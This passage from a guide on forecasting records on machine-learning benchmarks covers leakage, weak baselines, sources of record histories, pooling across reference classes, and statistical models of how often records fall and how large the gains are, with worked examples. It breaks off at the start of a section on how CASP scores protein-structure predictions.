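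Several recent networks beat the old method on other datasets in the same table, and the figures come from several papers whose set-ups may differ. For one simple model, forecasting 720 hours ahead on a sister dataset, the table lists an error of 0.605 from the original paper, and 0.839 and 0.743 from two attempts to repeat the work. A new system could beat this model comfortably or lose to it, depending on which figure its developers chose for comparison. In *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) trained about 5,000 networks to compare eight leading models on 14 datasets. Slight changes to the set-up or the metric undermined the belief that newer models were advancing the state of the art.

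Weak baselines matter most to forecasters when a question refers to "outperforming existing methods" or when forecasters build a history of results from the comparison tables in papers. Using a leaderboard avoids most of this problem, provided someone has entered the best conventional method.

### Leakage

Leakage is overlap between training data and test data that inflates a score. In the simplest case, the test questions and their answers were in the training data. Subtler kinds are easy to introduce by accident. A researcher may rescale a whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, so the training set carries information about the test set. With data collected over time, a model may learn from measurements made after the events it is supposed to predict. Reusing a test set also inflates scores, because developers gradually keep whatever happens to work on its questions.

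Leakage is a common cause of unreliable results in science that uses machine learning. McGreivy and Hakim cite a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan, which gathered evidence of reproducibility problems from 22 articles covering 17 fields. Unlike sampling noise, the error from leakage doesn't shrink as the number of test questions grows.

One way to test whether a model relies on similarities between the test and training data is to make the two less and less similar and see whether the score drops. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (2026) does this with molecules. It first splits them at random, which can put near-identical molecules in both the training and test sets. It then splits them by scaffold (the molecule's central framework), and finally keeps whole clusters of similar molecules together. A model that does well on the random split and badly on the others was probably relying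 on close relatives of the test molecules.

Whether that counts as leakage depends on what the model is for. A chemist making small changes to a known drug wants good predictions for close relatives, so a random split may be reasonable. For someone looking for a new class of drug, the same score would greatly overstate how well the model predicts. Ash and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a split that resembles the intended use.

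A fresh test gives stronger evidence. Researchers have built new test sets for two popular image-recognition benchmarks, and Møllersen and Holsbø report that accuracy fell by around 10%, although the ranking of the best methods again carried over. In time series, *It's TIME* introduces 50 new datasets so that models could not have trained on them. The protein structure contest CASP goes further with blind testing, in which nobody knows the answers when predictions are submitted. If a benchmark has neither new test data nor blind testing, a forecaster can still check how a record-setting system performs on questions written after its training ended. A sharp drop on those questions, without a similar drop for older systems, suggests that leakage contributed to the record.

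### Large enough to matter

With enough test cases, almost any difference is statistically significant, including differences nobody would notice in practice. For example, the latest F1 record on Matbench Discovery beat the previous one by 0.004. If precision and recall both rose by that much, the new model would find about 130 more of the 32,942 stable crystals, which is welcome but would change few laboratories' plans.

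Some fields have a threshold for how accurate a prediction must be to be useful. In computational chemistry it is "chemical accuracy", an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), which is roughly the accuracy of good laboratory measurements of reaction energies. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the energy barrier to a reaction changes the predicted rate by a factor of about five, and an error of 3 kcal/mol changes it by more than 100. A model that reduces the error from 3 to 2.5 kcal/mol may therefore set a clear record and still be of little use for predicting rates. A reduction from 1.2 to 0.9 is smaller, but it crosses the threshold. The threshold is a convention, and usefulness does not change sharply at exactly 1 kcal/mol.

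Errors in a benchmark's reference values also limit what a gain can mean. Many chemistry and materials benchmarks take their reference energies from density functional theory, which is itself often off by several kcal/mol. Once a model matches those energies to within 1 kcal/mol, further gains mean that it reproduces the theory more closely, but they don't necessarily bring its predictions closer to the true energies.

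Experimental error has a similar effect when the answers come from a laboratory. If the model's errors and the measurement errors are independent, then

(measured error)² = (model's true error)² + (experimental error)²

where each error is a root-mean-square, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight. Suppose repeated measurements of a property typically miss the true value by 0.5 units. A new model that lowers the measured error from 0.60 to 0.55 seems to have made a gain of 8%. But its true error has fallen from 0.33 to 0.23, a cut of almost a third. The formula also gives a warning sign. A measured error of 0.4 should be impossible here, so a paper that reports one has probably underestimated the experimental error or has a problem with leakage.

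Where no threshold exists, an improvement can be judged by how it affects the decision that the prediction will inform. Ash and colleagues compared three models that predict how well compounds dissolve in water, using 2,173 compounds. Two of the models had significantly lower average errors than the third, but a chemist learns very little from that alone. So they split the predictions at 100 micromolar, a typical threshold for good solubility in an oral drug. A compound labelled soluble was about equally likely to be soluble whichever model had labelled it. But one of the better models found 17 more of every 100 soluble compounds than the weaker model did, with a 95% interval of 15 to 19. A drug company that used the weaker model as a filter would discard those compounds.

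### A test for claimed records

A forecaster can ask six questions about any claimed record. If the bet depends only on a leaderboard score, a lucky record still counts, and the answers mainly help the forecaster judge how hard it will be to beat. If the bet is about real progress, a bad answer to any of the first five questions is a reason to leave the record out of the history of past records or give it less weight.

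1. Is the margin larger than the noise? On a test scored by right answers, it should be at least 2 standard errors of a single score if both systems answered the same questions, and 2.8 if they didn't. Related questions call for more.
2. How many entries or versions was this the best of? For ten similar ones, up to 1.5 standard errors of the score may be luck, unless someone has retested the winner on new questions.
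3. Did the developers train the system more than once, and does the gain clearly exceed the differences between runs?
4. Did it beat the best existing method, including conventional ones, under the same conditions?
5. Could the system have learned from the test answers or from close relatives of the test cases, and does its lead hold up on fresh ones?
6. What could a scientist do with the new system that the old one didn't allow?

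## Collecting past records and choosing what to compare with

To estimate how often a record falls, a forecaster needs a dated list of the records on one fixed version of a test. Most sources publish results instead of records, so the forecaster has to copy out every result with its date, put them in order, and set aside each one that doesn't beat everything before it. This example uses the six highest scores in There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*, a list of scores that developers reported for their own models:

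| Date | Model | Score | Margin (points) | Log-odds gain | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | GPT 5.2 Pro | 93.2% | – | – | – |
| 12 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 93.8% | 0.6 | 0.10 | 63 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 0.5 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT 5.4 Pro | 94.4% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 14 |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.2% | not a record | | |
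| 23 April 2026 | GPT 5.5 | 93.6% | not a record | | |

The two results that fell short are worth keeping because they show that developers were still trying, and that by 23 April the wait for the next record had already lasted 49 days. A forecaster who averages only the completed waits of 63, 7 and 14 days will expect records too often.

At these scores, the standard error on 198 questions is about 1.6 points, so none of the three margins is clearly larger than noise. The last margin equals a fifth of a question, which is possible only because developers average scores over several runs. To estimate real progress, it is better to treat the whole period as one small gain.

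Every row has to come from the same version of the test and the same kind of source. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the old and new versions of FrontierMath separately, and a record history should do the same. Mixing sources can distort the history even more. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. The gap, which Epoch AI attributes to differences in how the two tests were set up, is eight times the whole rise in the table.

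### Where to find the data in late 2026

Competition archives are often the most complete source, because they tend to list the losers as well as the winners. Kaggle publishes data on its competitions, and *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) uses that data to study fifteen years of contests. Most of these contests run once and then close, so they are useful for studying how scores improve over a few months, but much less useful for the years after.

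Live leaderboards cover longer periods. Besides Matbench Discovery, these include the Open Graph Benchmark (OGB) from Stanford University, which tests models on networks and molecules. Its leaderboards list each entry's date, score and spread between runs, and whether the developers used outside data. On one molecule test, a score of 0.8475 from February 2024 was the record until March 2026, when a new entry reached 0.8476. That difference is smaller than either entry's reported spread (0.0003 and 0.0002), so the two are effectively tied.

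A leaderboard may show no new records for a while just because nobody updated it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of saturation, found that many leaderboards lack regular updates and may omit new models.

For language models, the easiest place to start is Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024). Anyone can download its data free, along with a sample script that tracks the best model on a benchmark over time. It combines results from Epoch AI's own tests with scores from outside leaderboards, and gives the source of each outside score. But it is of limited use for the sciences, because GPQA Diamond is the only science exam among the thirteen tests that Epoch AI runs itself, counting old and new versions separately. Most of the others cover mathematics, programming and games.

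Until 2025, many researchers would have looked first at Papers with Code, a community site that began in 2018 and linked machine learning papers to their code and reported results. Meta, which owned the site, shut it down in July 2025, according to *Papers with Code* (2026), a page by Codesota, which hopes to succeed it. The old address now leads to a list of popular papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) says the historical benchmark tables are among the information that nobody can now fully recover.

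A good part of Papers with Code survives in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, which holds five datasets, including the evaluation tables, in files from the end of July 2025. The files are useful for records up to that date but contain nothing later.

A Hugging Face engineer launched a successor to Papers with Code at a new address in May 2026. A week later it held about 3,000 results (Niels, 2026, *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*). It was a poor source of base rates at that stage because the engineer had added only papers already known to hold records (nielz_r, *Reviving Papers with Code*), and such a list leaves out most of the earlier records that those papers broke.

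Software can also extract scores directly from papers. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes a system that does this for models that learn from networks. Its safeguards against combining results from incompatible tests miss some cases, and according to the project, even people find compatibility hard to judge. The collected scores provide more evidence of weak baselines in papers' comparison tables. In 57.3% of papers that reported results on the Cornell dataset, no advanced method scored as high as the best known result for a multilayer perceptron, a simple type of neural network.

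### Three reference classes

The narrowest reference class is the benchmark's own history. It has the same metric and difficulty as the record being forecast, and mostly the same competitors, but very few cases. Matbench Discovery has had eight new F1 records since its first entry, which is many for a scientific benchmark.

A wider reference class includes other benchmarks in the same science. They use similar data and often attract the same research groups, so a new method or a large new dataset may improve the records on several of them at once. They are therefore relevant, but ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent benchmarks would.

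The widest reference class, all machine-learning benchmarks, has thousands of members. That is enough to estimate how often scores suddenly improve after a long stagnation, which can't be estimated from one benchmark's history. However, most of these benchmarks test image or text tasks, so their rate may be badly wrong for benchmarks on crystals.

A forecaster can use different reference classes for different questions. The benchmark's own history is usually the best guide to how often teams submit results. It usually has too few cases to estimate the size of gains, so other benchmarks in the same science are worth adding. The widest class is most useful for rare events.

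Pooling means combining cases from several benchmarks. The simplest way to pool records is to add them up and divide by the total years of observation. If three benchmarks had eight records in four years, two in five years and none in three, the total is ten records in twelve benchmark-years, or 0.83 per benchmark-year. Margins need to be on a common scale, such as log-odds or years of progress, before they can be pooled.

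Simple pooling ignores the fact that the benchmark in question is more relevant than the others. Partial pooling gives it extra weight. Suppose s of the benchmark's own n records were large enough to count, and a share q of the records in the wider class were. The combined estimate is

(s + kq) / (n + k)

where k is the number of cases that the wider class is worth. It should be large if the benchmarks in the class behave alike, and small if they vary a lot.

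For example, three of the eight records on Matbench Discovery closed at least 15% of the gap to a perfect score. All three were set in 2024, and none of the three records set since then closed that much. Using only those last three would put the chance that a new record does so at zero, which is absurd. Suppose that 20% of records on other chemistry and materials benchmarks closed that much of the gap, and that the forecaster sets k at 10. The estimate is then (0 + 2)/(3 + 10), or 15%. With all eight records, it is (3 + 2)/(8 + 10), or 28%. The choice of which records to include still matters, but much less than when the estimates were 0% and 38%.

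Epoch AI pools language-model tests differently, by fitting the scores from 59 benchmarks to a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. One reason is that a benchmark is only useful for comparing models while their scores are in the middle of its range, and Epoch AI notes that models now pass through the middle very quickly. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. This is useful evidence on how often the lead changes, but a gain in index points doesn't translate directly into points on a particular benchmark.

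### Two surveys of past records

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) is the largest published survey of how AI records develop. It uses results from Papers with Code to track records on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from 2008 to mid-2021. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more dates, so the rest had hardly any history to study.

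Ott and colleagues then grouped the record curves by shape, using only those with at least five entries spread over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, some of which had more than one metric:

| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

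The middle group is the evidence for the survey's finding that many benchmarks quickly approach saturation. But these curves flattened near the best result anyone had reported, which could be far below a perfect score. Ott and colleagues acknowledge that a curve may also flatten because methods have stalled or researchers have lost interest.

Extrapolating a flat stretch is risky, because bursts were common and Ott and colleagues found no clear pattern that would have predicted them. The 22% is the share of whole histories with that shape, which the researchers could identify only afterwards, so it should not be read as the chance of a burst next year.

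To compare gains across metrics, they divided each one by the total gain on its benchmark:

rᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (M − A)

Here Rᵢ is the new record, Rᵢ₋₁ is the one before it, A is the first result and M is the latest record. This measure works for describing past records but not for forecasting, because M changes with each new record. The jump of 0.160 on Matbench Discovery in February 2024 made up 62% of all progress on the benchmark up to that point, but it makes up 44% of the progress to date. The shares on each benchmark also add up to 100%, so a benchmark with few records will always seem to have had large jumps.

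Ott and colleagues also tested how complete the survey's data were. They sampled 365 papers that cited 20 of the datasets and found that 14 of the papers reported new records. They estimated from this sample that Papers with Code had captured about a third of all papers with records. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be between a fifth and a half.

Missing records distort base rates by making new records look rarer and single jumps look larger than they are, because two steps merge into one. If the Matbench Discovery leaderboard had left out ORB v2 MPA, the history would show one jump of 0.088 in October 2024 instead of two, of 0.051 and 0.037. Cumulative gains are much less affected, since a missing step in the middle doesn't change the total. A forecaster with incomplete data should therefore trust yearly totals more than the list of jumps.

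The other survey, *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, 2021), looked at who sets records. It linked about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks to the papers behind them, and grouped the researchers and institutions into communities. Communities that combined several institutions, mixed universities with companies and kept working on the same benchmark were more likely to beat the record. Including a large technology company such as Google or Microsoft also helped, according to a summary in AI Watch's *AI research* (2021).

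This is a reason to raise the estimate only modestly when such a group is working on a benchmark. Persistent groups may succeed partly because they try more often, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn against extending the results beyond the benchmarks they chose.

Little of this history concerns the natural sciences, though Yin and Wang's later study included protein structures and superconductors. In biology, even finding the benchmarks is difficult. *Benchmarking and Evaluation of AI Models in Biology* (2025), which came out of a workshop on modelling cells, describes data, leaderboards and models scattered across many platforms. A forecaster who wants a reference class for a particular science will usually have to build it by hand.

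### Results that never reach the history

Researchers often abandon benchmarks, and someone who searches today for "materials benchmarks" will mostly find the active ones, where records fall often. Using only those would overestimate how often records are beaten. A forecaster can avoid this by listing the benchmarks in use at some past date, such as January 2022, and following each one to the present, including the years with no new results. This list will also include tests that evaluators later retired because models scored near the maximum. Leaving those out would bias the estimate downward.

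Failed attempts are missing too, because researchers seldom publish a model that falls short of the record. This has little effect on estimates of records per year, which require only the number of records and the time that passed. But it can make estimates of the chance that a particular model will set a record far too high. If ten teams tried last year and only the two that succeeded published, the success rate would appear to be 100% instead of 20%.

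Companies also choose which results to announce. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's releases, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. For most of them, a forecaster can't compile a history of records across companies from announcements alone. GPQA Diamond is one of the few benchmarks in wide use.

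There is no standard discount for selective reporting. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried to estimate one from the Papers with Code archive by modeling the decision to report a score together with the score itself. Eight of the 13 fits failed. Among the other five, even the direction of the estimated bias varied, from strongly positive for one pair of image benchmarks to strongly negative for machine translation.

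Memory also biases the choice of past cases. People asked about AI in science tend to think of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, rather than the many years in which some other benchmark rose by half a point. Question-writers often choose a benchmark because its record has just jumped, so the most recent gain is likely to be larger than usual. That gain belongs in the history, but as one case among the others.

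## From past records to a probability

To turn a dated list of records into a probability, a forecaster has to estimate how many new records will be set before the deadline and how large each improvement is likely to be. *A Simple Random Walk Model for Predicting Track and Field World Records* models the chance that an athletics record is broken and, separately, the size of the improvement.

### Records as lucky draws

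The simplest theory of records treats every attempt as an independent draw from the same distribution of scores. The latest of n attempts is then as likely as any other to be the best, so it sets a record with probability 1/n. The tenth attempt has a 10% chance and the hundredth has a 1% chance. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, explains that this holds whatever the distribution looks like. The expected number of records in n attempts, counting the first, is

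1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

This comes to about five records in the first 100 attempts and only two or so in the next 900.

Under this theory, the waits between records grow by a factor of about e, or 2.7, each time, as Erdil and Sevilla (2023) prove in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. A record that is the best of n attempts survives the next k attempts with probability n/(n + k), so it has even odds of lasting until the number of attempts has doubled. Some records last so much longer that the average wait is infinite.

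Records on real benchmarks do not follow this pattern. On Matbench Discovery, the crystal-stability benchmark, the first and eighth gaps between F1 records were both six months. If entries had arrived at a steady pace, independent draws would have made the eighth gap about e⁷ times as long as the first, or roughly 550 years. The leaderboard also shows nine records among 49 entries, while independent draws would produce about 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Erdil and Sevilla found that gaps on machine learning benchmarks either stay constant or lengthen slowly, and considered the mismatch with independent draws too obvious to need a statistical test.

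The theory fails because more people enter over time and because later entries tend to be better. Krug reviews a model for each case. If only the number of entries grows, the chance of a record this year is this year's entries divided by all entries so far. If entries double every year, that chance approaches one half. The statistician Yang tried to explain Olympic records this way, but the estimated growth of 8% between Games was too slow to account for how often records were broken.

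Records also arrive at a constant rate when entries improve steadily. For one common distribution of scores, each entry sets a record with probability 1 − e^(−c/b), where c is the average improvement from one entry to the next and b measures how widely scores vary. If c is a tenth of b, about 9.5% of entries set records.

A forecaster usually can't tell how much each explanation contributes. Erdil and Sevilla also point out that if the number of attempts and the distribution of scores can both vary freely, the theory can fit any history, so it explains little. Still, both explanations make a constant rate a more sensible starting point than a rate that falls as 1/n.

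Yin and Wang propose a newer model in which records slow down, but much less than under independent draws. Some attempts start from scratch, while others take the current best solution and try to improve one component at a time. Each success moves the search on to a component that nobody has refined yet, so one record makes another more likely soon afterwards. The expected number of records grows roughly as n/ln n. If n attempts have been made in total and q since the last record, the chance that the next w attempts all fail is approximately

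n/(n + w) × q/(q + w)

If the last record came ten attempts ago, after 100 attempts in total, the chance of a new one within the next ten is about 55%. If it came 50 attempts ago, the chance is 24%. If the attempts were independent draws, the chance would be 9% in both cases. To use this formula for a bet with a deadline, a forecaster also has to predict how many attempts will be made by then.

The model implies that records should fall faster when competitors can see and build on the leading solution. Yin and Wang tested this by comparing programming contests that hid solutions for the first two days with contests that showed them throughout. The contests that showed solutions throughout produced about 2.3 times as many records over the same interval. This is a reason to expect more records on a benchmark where the leaders publish their code.

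### From an arrival rate to a chance

Most forecasters will want to work in calendar time. If records arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

Six records in three years give a rate of two a year. The chance of another within a year is therefore 1 − e^(−2), or 86%.

This calculation treats the rate as known, but six records are too few to estimate it precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.7 to 4.4 records a year, which would put the chance between 52% and 99%.

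The usual way to include this uncertainty is to give the rate a probability distribution and update it on the history. A gamma distribution is convenient because the update is simple addition. It has two parameters, a shape a and a rate b, and its average is a/b. After S records in T years, the shape becomes a + S and the rate becomes b + T. The chance of no record in the next t years is

((b + T)/(b + T + t))^(a + S)

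With a = 1 and b = 1, six records in three years give a (4/5)⁷, or 21%, chance of no record, so the chance of at least one is 79%. This starting distribution, or prior, works like an extra year of data containing one record. It lowers the average rate from 2 to 1.75 a year, which accounts for about half of the drop from 86% to 79%. The other half comes from uncertainty about the rate.

The prior is a choice, and it can depend on something as arbitrary as the unit of time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows this problem with Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (S + 1)/(N + 2) after S successes in N trials. If a region has had no earthquakes for a decade, the rule gives a two-thirds chance that the next decade will also have none when the past decade counts as one trial, but 52% when it counts as ten yearly trials.

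They use a prior that doesn't favour any unit of time, and add one imaginary past event so that the formula works even when no event has happened yet. The chance of no record in the next t years is then (1 + t/T)^−(S+1). If the forecaster measures time from the first record, that record was bound to be in the window and contains no information about the rate, so the exponent becomes −S. This exponent is right for most leaderboards, because the first entry is always a record.

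| Method, for six records in three years | Chance of another within a year |
|---|---|
| Rate of exactly two a year | 86% |
| Gamma prior with shape 1 and rate 1 | 79% |
| Time-invariant rule, window chosen independently | 87% |
| Time-invariant rule, window starts at the first record | 82% |

The differences are small here but can be large for a shorter history. With only one record in three years, the first three methods give 28%, 36% and 44%. A prior based on similar benchmarks is then better. If those benchmarks average 0.8 records a year and the forecaster wants that average to count as much as two years of data, the prior has a shape of 1.6 and a rate of 2.

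None of these formulas allows for records coming in bunches. With a constant rate, the variance of the number of records equals its mean, but Yin and Wang found that it grows roughly as the square of the mean. The constant-rate formula therefore underestimates the chance of a long period without a record, which matters most for questions that run for several years.

### How often language models improve

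*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight leading language-model laboratories improved their scores on 20 benchmarks. A typical laboratory took between 2.5 and 3.3 months to beat its own best score, depending on the field. Reasoning tests, which included GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, were at the fast end of that range. The median wait was 2.6 months for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic, 3.6 for Google and 4.8 for Meta. The paper reports these figures only in an appendix, as inputs to a simulation of the AI market.

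A laboratory's best score is often below the overall record, so these figures can't be used directly to estimate how often records are set. They also make improvement look faster than it is on a typical benchmark, because Dave and colleagues dropped every case in which a laboratory had improved on a benchmark fewer than two times and, for three saturated tests, ignored everything after the last overall record. Those choices made sense for measuring how often companies release better models, but a forecaster also needs to count long periods without improvement.

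The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many language-model tests, also changes quickly. It has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Some of these changes came from tiny gains. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex both passed GPT-5.2 Pro by about one point, but Epoch AI gives each of them an uncertainty interval more than ten points wide. Forecasters should therefore use a much higher rate for a question about who is in first place than for one about a gain large enough to notice.

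### How large the next gain will be

Erdil and Sevilla describe their article as the first to study the forecasting of machine learning benchmarks. They started with speedrunning, in which people try to finish a video game as fast as possible, because it has much longer histories on a single scale. They collected 1,731 world records in 25 categories, each with at least 50 records, and found that the typical improvement shrinks steadily as records accumulate. The pattern is close to a power law, so each doubling of the number of records cuts the typical improvement by about the same fraction, which is nearly half for speedruns.

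They fitted this pattern to the first ten records in each category and used it to predict the size of the later ones. The forecasts had an error of 3.20%, slightly but reliably better than the 3.33% from predicting no change. They also beat a moving average of recent gains, but the margin could easily be luck. When the researchers added a simple model of the waits and predicted the record eight weeks ahead, the error was 3.17%, against 3.99% for predicting no change.

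For machine learning, they took 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks from Papers with Code, up to November 2021. All the scores were accuracies, error rates or similar measures between 0 and 100%. The model describes the size of the gain in log-odds:

ln(gain) = α + β ln t + ε

Here t is the number of the improvement, so t = 5 for the fifth. α sets the size of the first gain and may differ between benchmarks, β controls how quickly gains shrink, and ε is random variation, assumed to be normally distributed. Erdil and Sevilla fitted the equation to 967 gains on the 254 benchmarks that had at least three improvements, leaving out the last gain on each benchmark to test the model. The average α was −1.545 and β was −0.573.

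The median first gain is therefore e^(−1.545), or 0.21 in log-odds. Each doubling of t cuts the median gain by about a third, a slower decline than in speedrunning. The median fifth gain is 0.085 and the median tenth gain is 0.057.

Individual gains vary widely around these medians. The variance of ε is 1.16 and the variance of α between benchmarks is 0.20, so the logarithm of the gain has a standard deviation of 1.17. If a benchmark's fifth improvement starts from a record of 80%, the median new record is 81.3%, and the central 90% of outcomes run from 80.2% to 87.7%. Because a few gains are very large, the average gain is about twice the median.

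On the gains left out of the fit, the model's L2 error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for predicting no change. The average miss was 10.6% for the model and 16.9% for predicting no change. No change is a fairly weak baseline, because every case in the test was an actual improvement and the prediction was therefore certain to be too low. A moving average was the harder baseline to beat in speedrunning, but the histories here were too short for a good comparison with one. The result supports using the model to estimate the size of a gain once a record has been beaten, but the test did not cover whether a record will be beaten.

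Gains ten times the recent size should come about once in fifty records, which is the finding most relevant to bets. Erdil and Sevilla found that roughly 2% of forecasts were off by a factor of more than seven, about what the normal distribution implies. Using the fitted figures, the chance of a gain at least ten times the median is 1.6% if the benchmark's own α is known and 2.4% if it isn't.

They also read the slow decline as a sign that benchmarks were far from their limits. In the model, total progress on a benchmark has a ceiling only if β is below −1. With β at −0.57, the error rate would eventually fall to zero. They doubted this could last, because most tests probably have some errors that no system can eliminate, and they expected gains to shrink faster as scores approached that limit. The coefficients may therefore be unreliable on a test where the remaining mistakes could be mostly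 errors in the answer key.

### A worked probability

Suppose the record on a benchmark is 80%, after four improvements at a rate of about two a year. We are betting on whether the error rate will fall from 20% to 10% within a year.

1. **Convert the gain to log-odds.** The odds of a right answer have to rise from 4 to 9, so the gain is ln 9 − ln 4 = 0.811.
2. **Find the median size of the next gain.** This will be the fifth improvement, so the median is e^(−1.545 − 0.573 × ln 5) = 0.085. The bet needs a gain nearly ten times as large.
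3. **Measure the distance in standard deviations.** The standard deviation is √(1.1615 + 0.203) = 1.168. The required gain is (ln 0.811 − ln 0.085)/1.168 = 1.93 standard deviations above the median.
4. **Look up the chance for one record.** A normal variable is more than 1.93 standard deviations above its median about 2.7% of the time.
5. **Allow for the number of records.** With two records expected, the expected number of jumps this large is 2 × 0.027 = 0.053. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.053), or about 5%.
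6. **Add smaller gains together if the bet is on the cumulative gain.** Two gains can add up to 0.811 even if neither is large enough alone. There is no simple formula for this, but a computer can draw many pairs of gains from the distribution and count how often the total is large enough. The answer is about 7%.

The last figure assumes exactly two records. If the number varies randomly around an average of two, the chance rises to about 8%, because years with three or four records raise it more than years with none or one lower it. The fifth step does not account for the slightly smaller median of the sixth gain, but this makes almost no difference.

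Uncertainty about the arrival rate matters more than the method of estimating the average rate, which changes the probability by less than a percentage point. If the rate of two a year came from six records in three years, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 4.4 a year, and the chance of a single jump this large would be between 2% and 11%.

The benchmark's own past gains can improve the estimate. Dividing the variance of ε by the variance of α gives 5.7, so the average for all benchmarks should count for about as much as six past gains on this one. This ratio works like the k used for partial pooling. With four past gains, the benchmark's own history gets a weight of 4/(4 + 5.7), or 41%. If those gains were typically twice as large as the model predicts, the forecaster should multiply the predicted median by 2^0.41, or 1.33. The chance that the next record halves the error rate then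 rises from 2.7% to about 4.1%.

### How far to trust the coefficients

The coefficients describe machine learning in 2021 and earlier, and an old average can be badly wrong if the trend has changed since. Progress may have been slower before ChatGPT. When Epoch AI added models from before 2023 to its analysis of language models, the forecast for three years ahead dropped from about 4.5 to 3.8 units on its capability scale.

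Few of the benchmarks came from the natural sciences, but Matbench Discovery, which began after the data end, offers a rough check on how the model does there. Its eight gains in F1, converted to log-odds, were typically about twice the model's medians. The first gain and the three most recent were fairly close to the predictions, but the three gains of 2024 were four to eight times the median. The model treats each gain's random variation as independent, so it would rarely produce three such gains in a row.

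There is evidence from the electronics industry against extrapolating a large gain for long. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 1.74 million electronic components. They looked for years in which the best available performance, such as memory speed, rose by more than about 26%. In a detailed sample of 29 capabilities, 77.8% of these episodes lasted a single year. Over three-year periods that began with such a rise, the first year supplied 79.3% of the total gain on average. Choosing periods that start with a large rise partly guarantees a high first-year share, and results for electronic components may not carry over to AI benchmarks. Still, the crystal records fit the pattern, with a burst in 2024 and small gains afterwards.

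M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether more information about a market improves the forecasts. For 204 capabilities, they added 20 market measures, such as competition between manufacturers and the mix of products on sale, to the record history. The forecasts did not improve, which is modest evidence for putting effort into a clean record history before adding other indicators.

Short benchmark histories limit what we can learn about how gains shrink. The longest history in Erdil and Sevilla's data has 13 improvements, and the benchmarks used in the fit averaged 3.8 each. An alternative model in which gains shrink exponentially fit almost as well, with an L2 error of 17.3% compared with 16.9%. The two models can make similar predictions for the fifth record but very different ones for the thirtieth.

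Fitting a smooth curve to the record itself is limited by the same shortage of data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves with four parameters to the best scores on several exams. It had seven data points for MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and eight for GPQA Diamond. The preferred curve for GPQA Diamond levelled off at 92%, but the record has since reached 96.3%. Another curve shape had fitted the same points almost as well, so the 92% ceiling was never well established.

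Missing records also affect the coefficients, since Papers with Code probably captured only about a third of the papers that set records. The fifth improvement in its data may have been the fifteenth, so anyone who applies the coefficients to a complete leaderboard will probably overestimate single jumps. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found related problems in language-model data. It began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones but became an audit of the data because records were sparse, benchmark versions did not keep the same scale, and much of the data came from a few sources.

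The estimated chance of a very large gain depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution. Replacing the normal distribution with one that has heavier tails (a Student's t with five degrees of freedom and the same variance) leaves the worked example at 2.7%. But for a gain 30 times the median, which would take the record from 80% to 98% at once, the chance rises from about 0.2% to 0.7%. The data contain too few such gains to show which figure is closer. A forecaster can put some trust in the model for gains up to about ten times the median, but the model doesn't justify offering odds of 500 to 1 against a larger one.

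## Protein structure prediction, 1994 to 2026

CASP, the blind contest in predicting protein structures, has taken place every two years since 1994 and has the longest history in the field. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and determining that shape by experiment can take months or years. CASP's organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories are about to determine, give contestants only the amino acid sequences, and later compare the predictions with the experimental results. CASP13, the 2018 round, drew more than 57,000 predictions from 98 research groups, according to the organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019). The assessors did not know whose predictions they were scoring.

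### How CASP scores a prediction

The usual score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one as closely as it can, then measures how far the central carbon atom of each amino acid is from its true position. The score is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4

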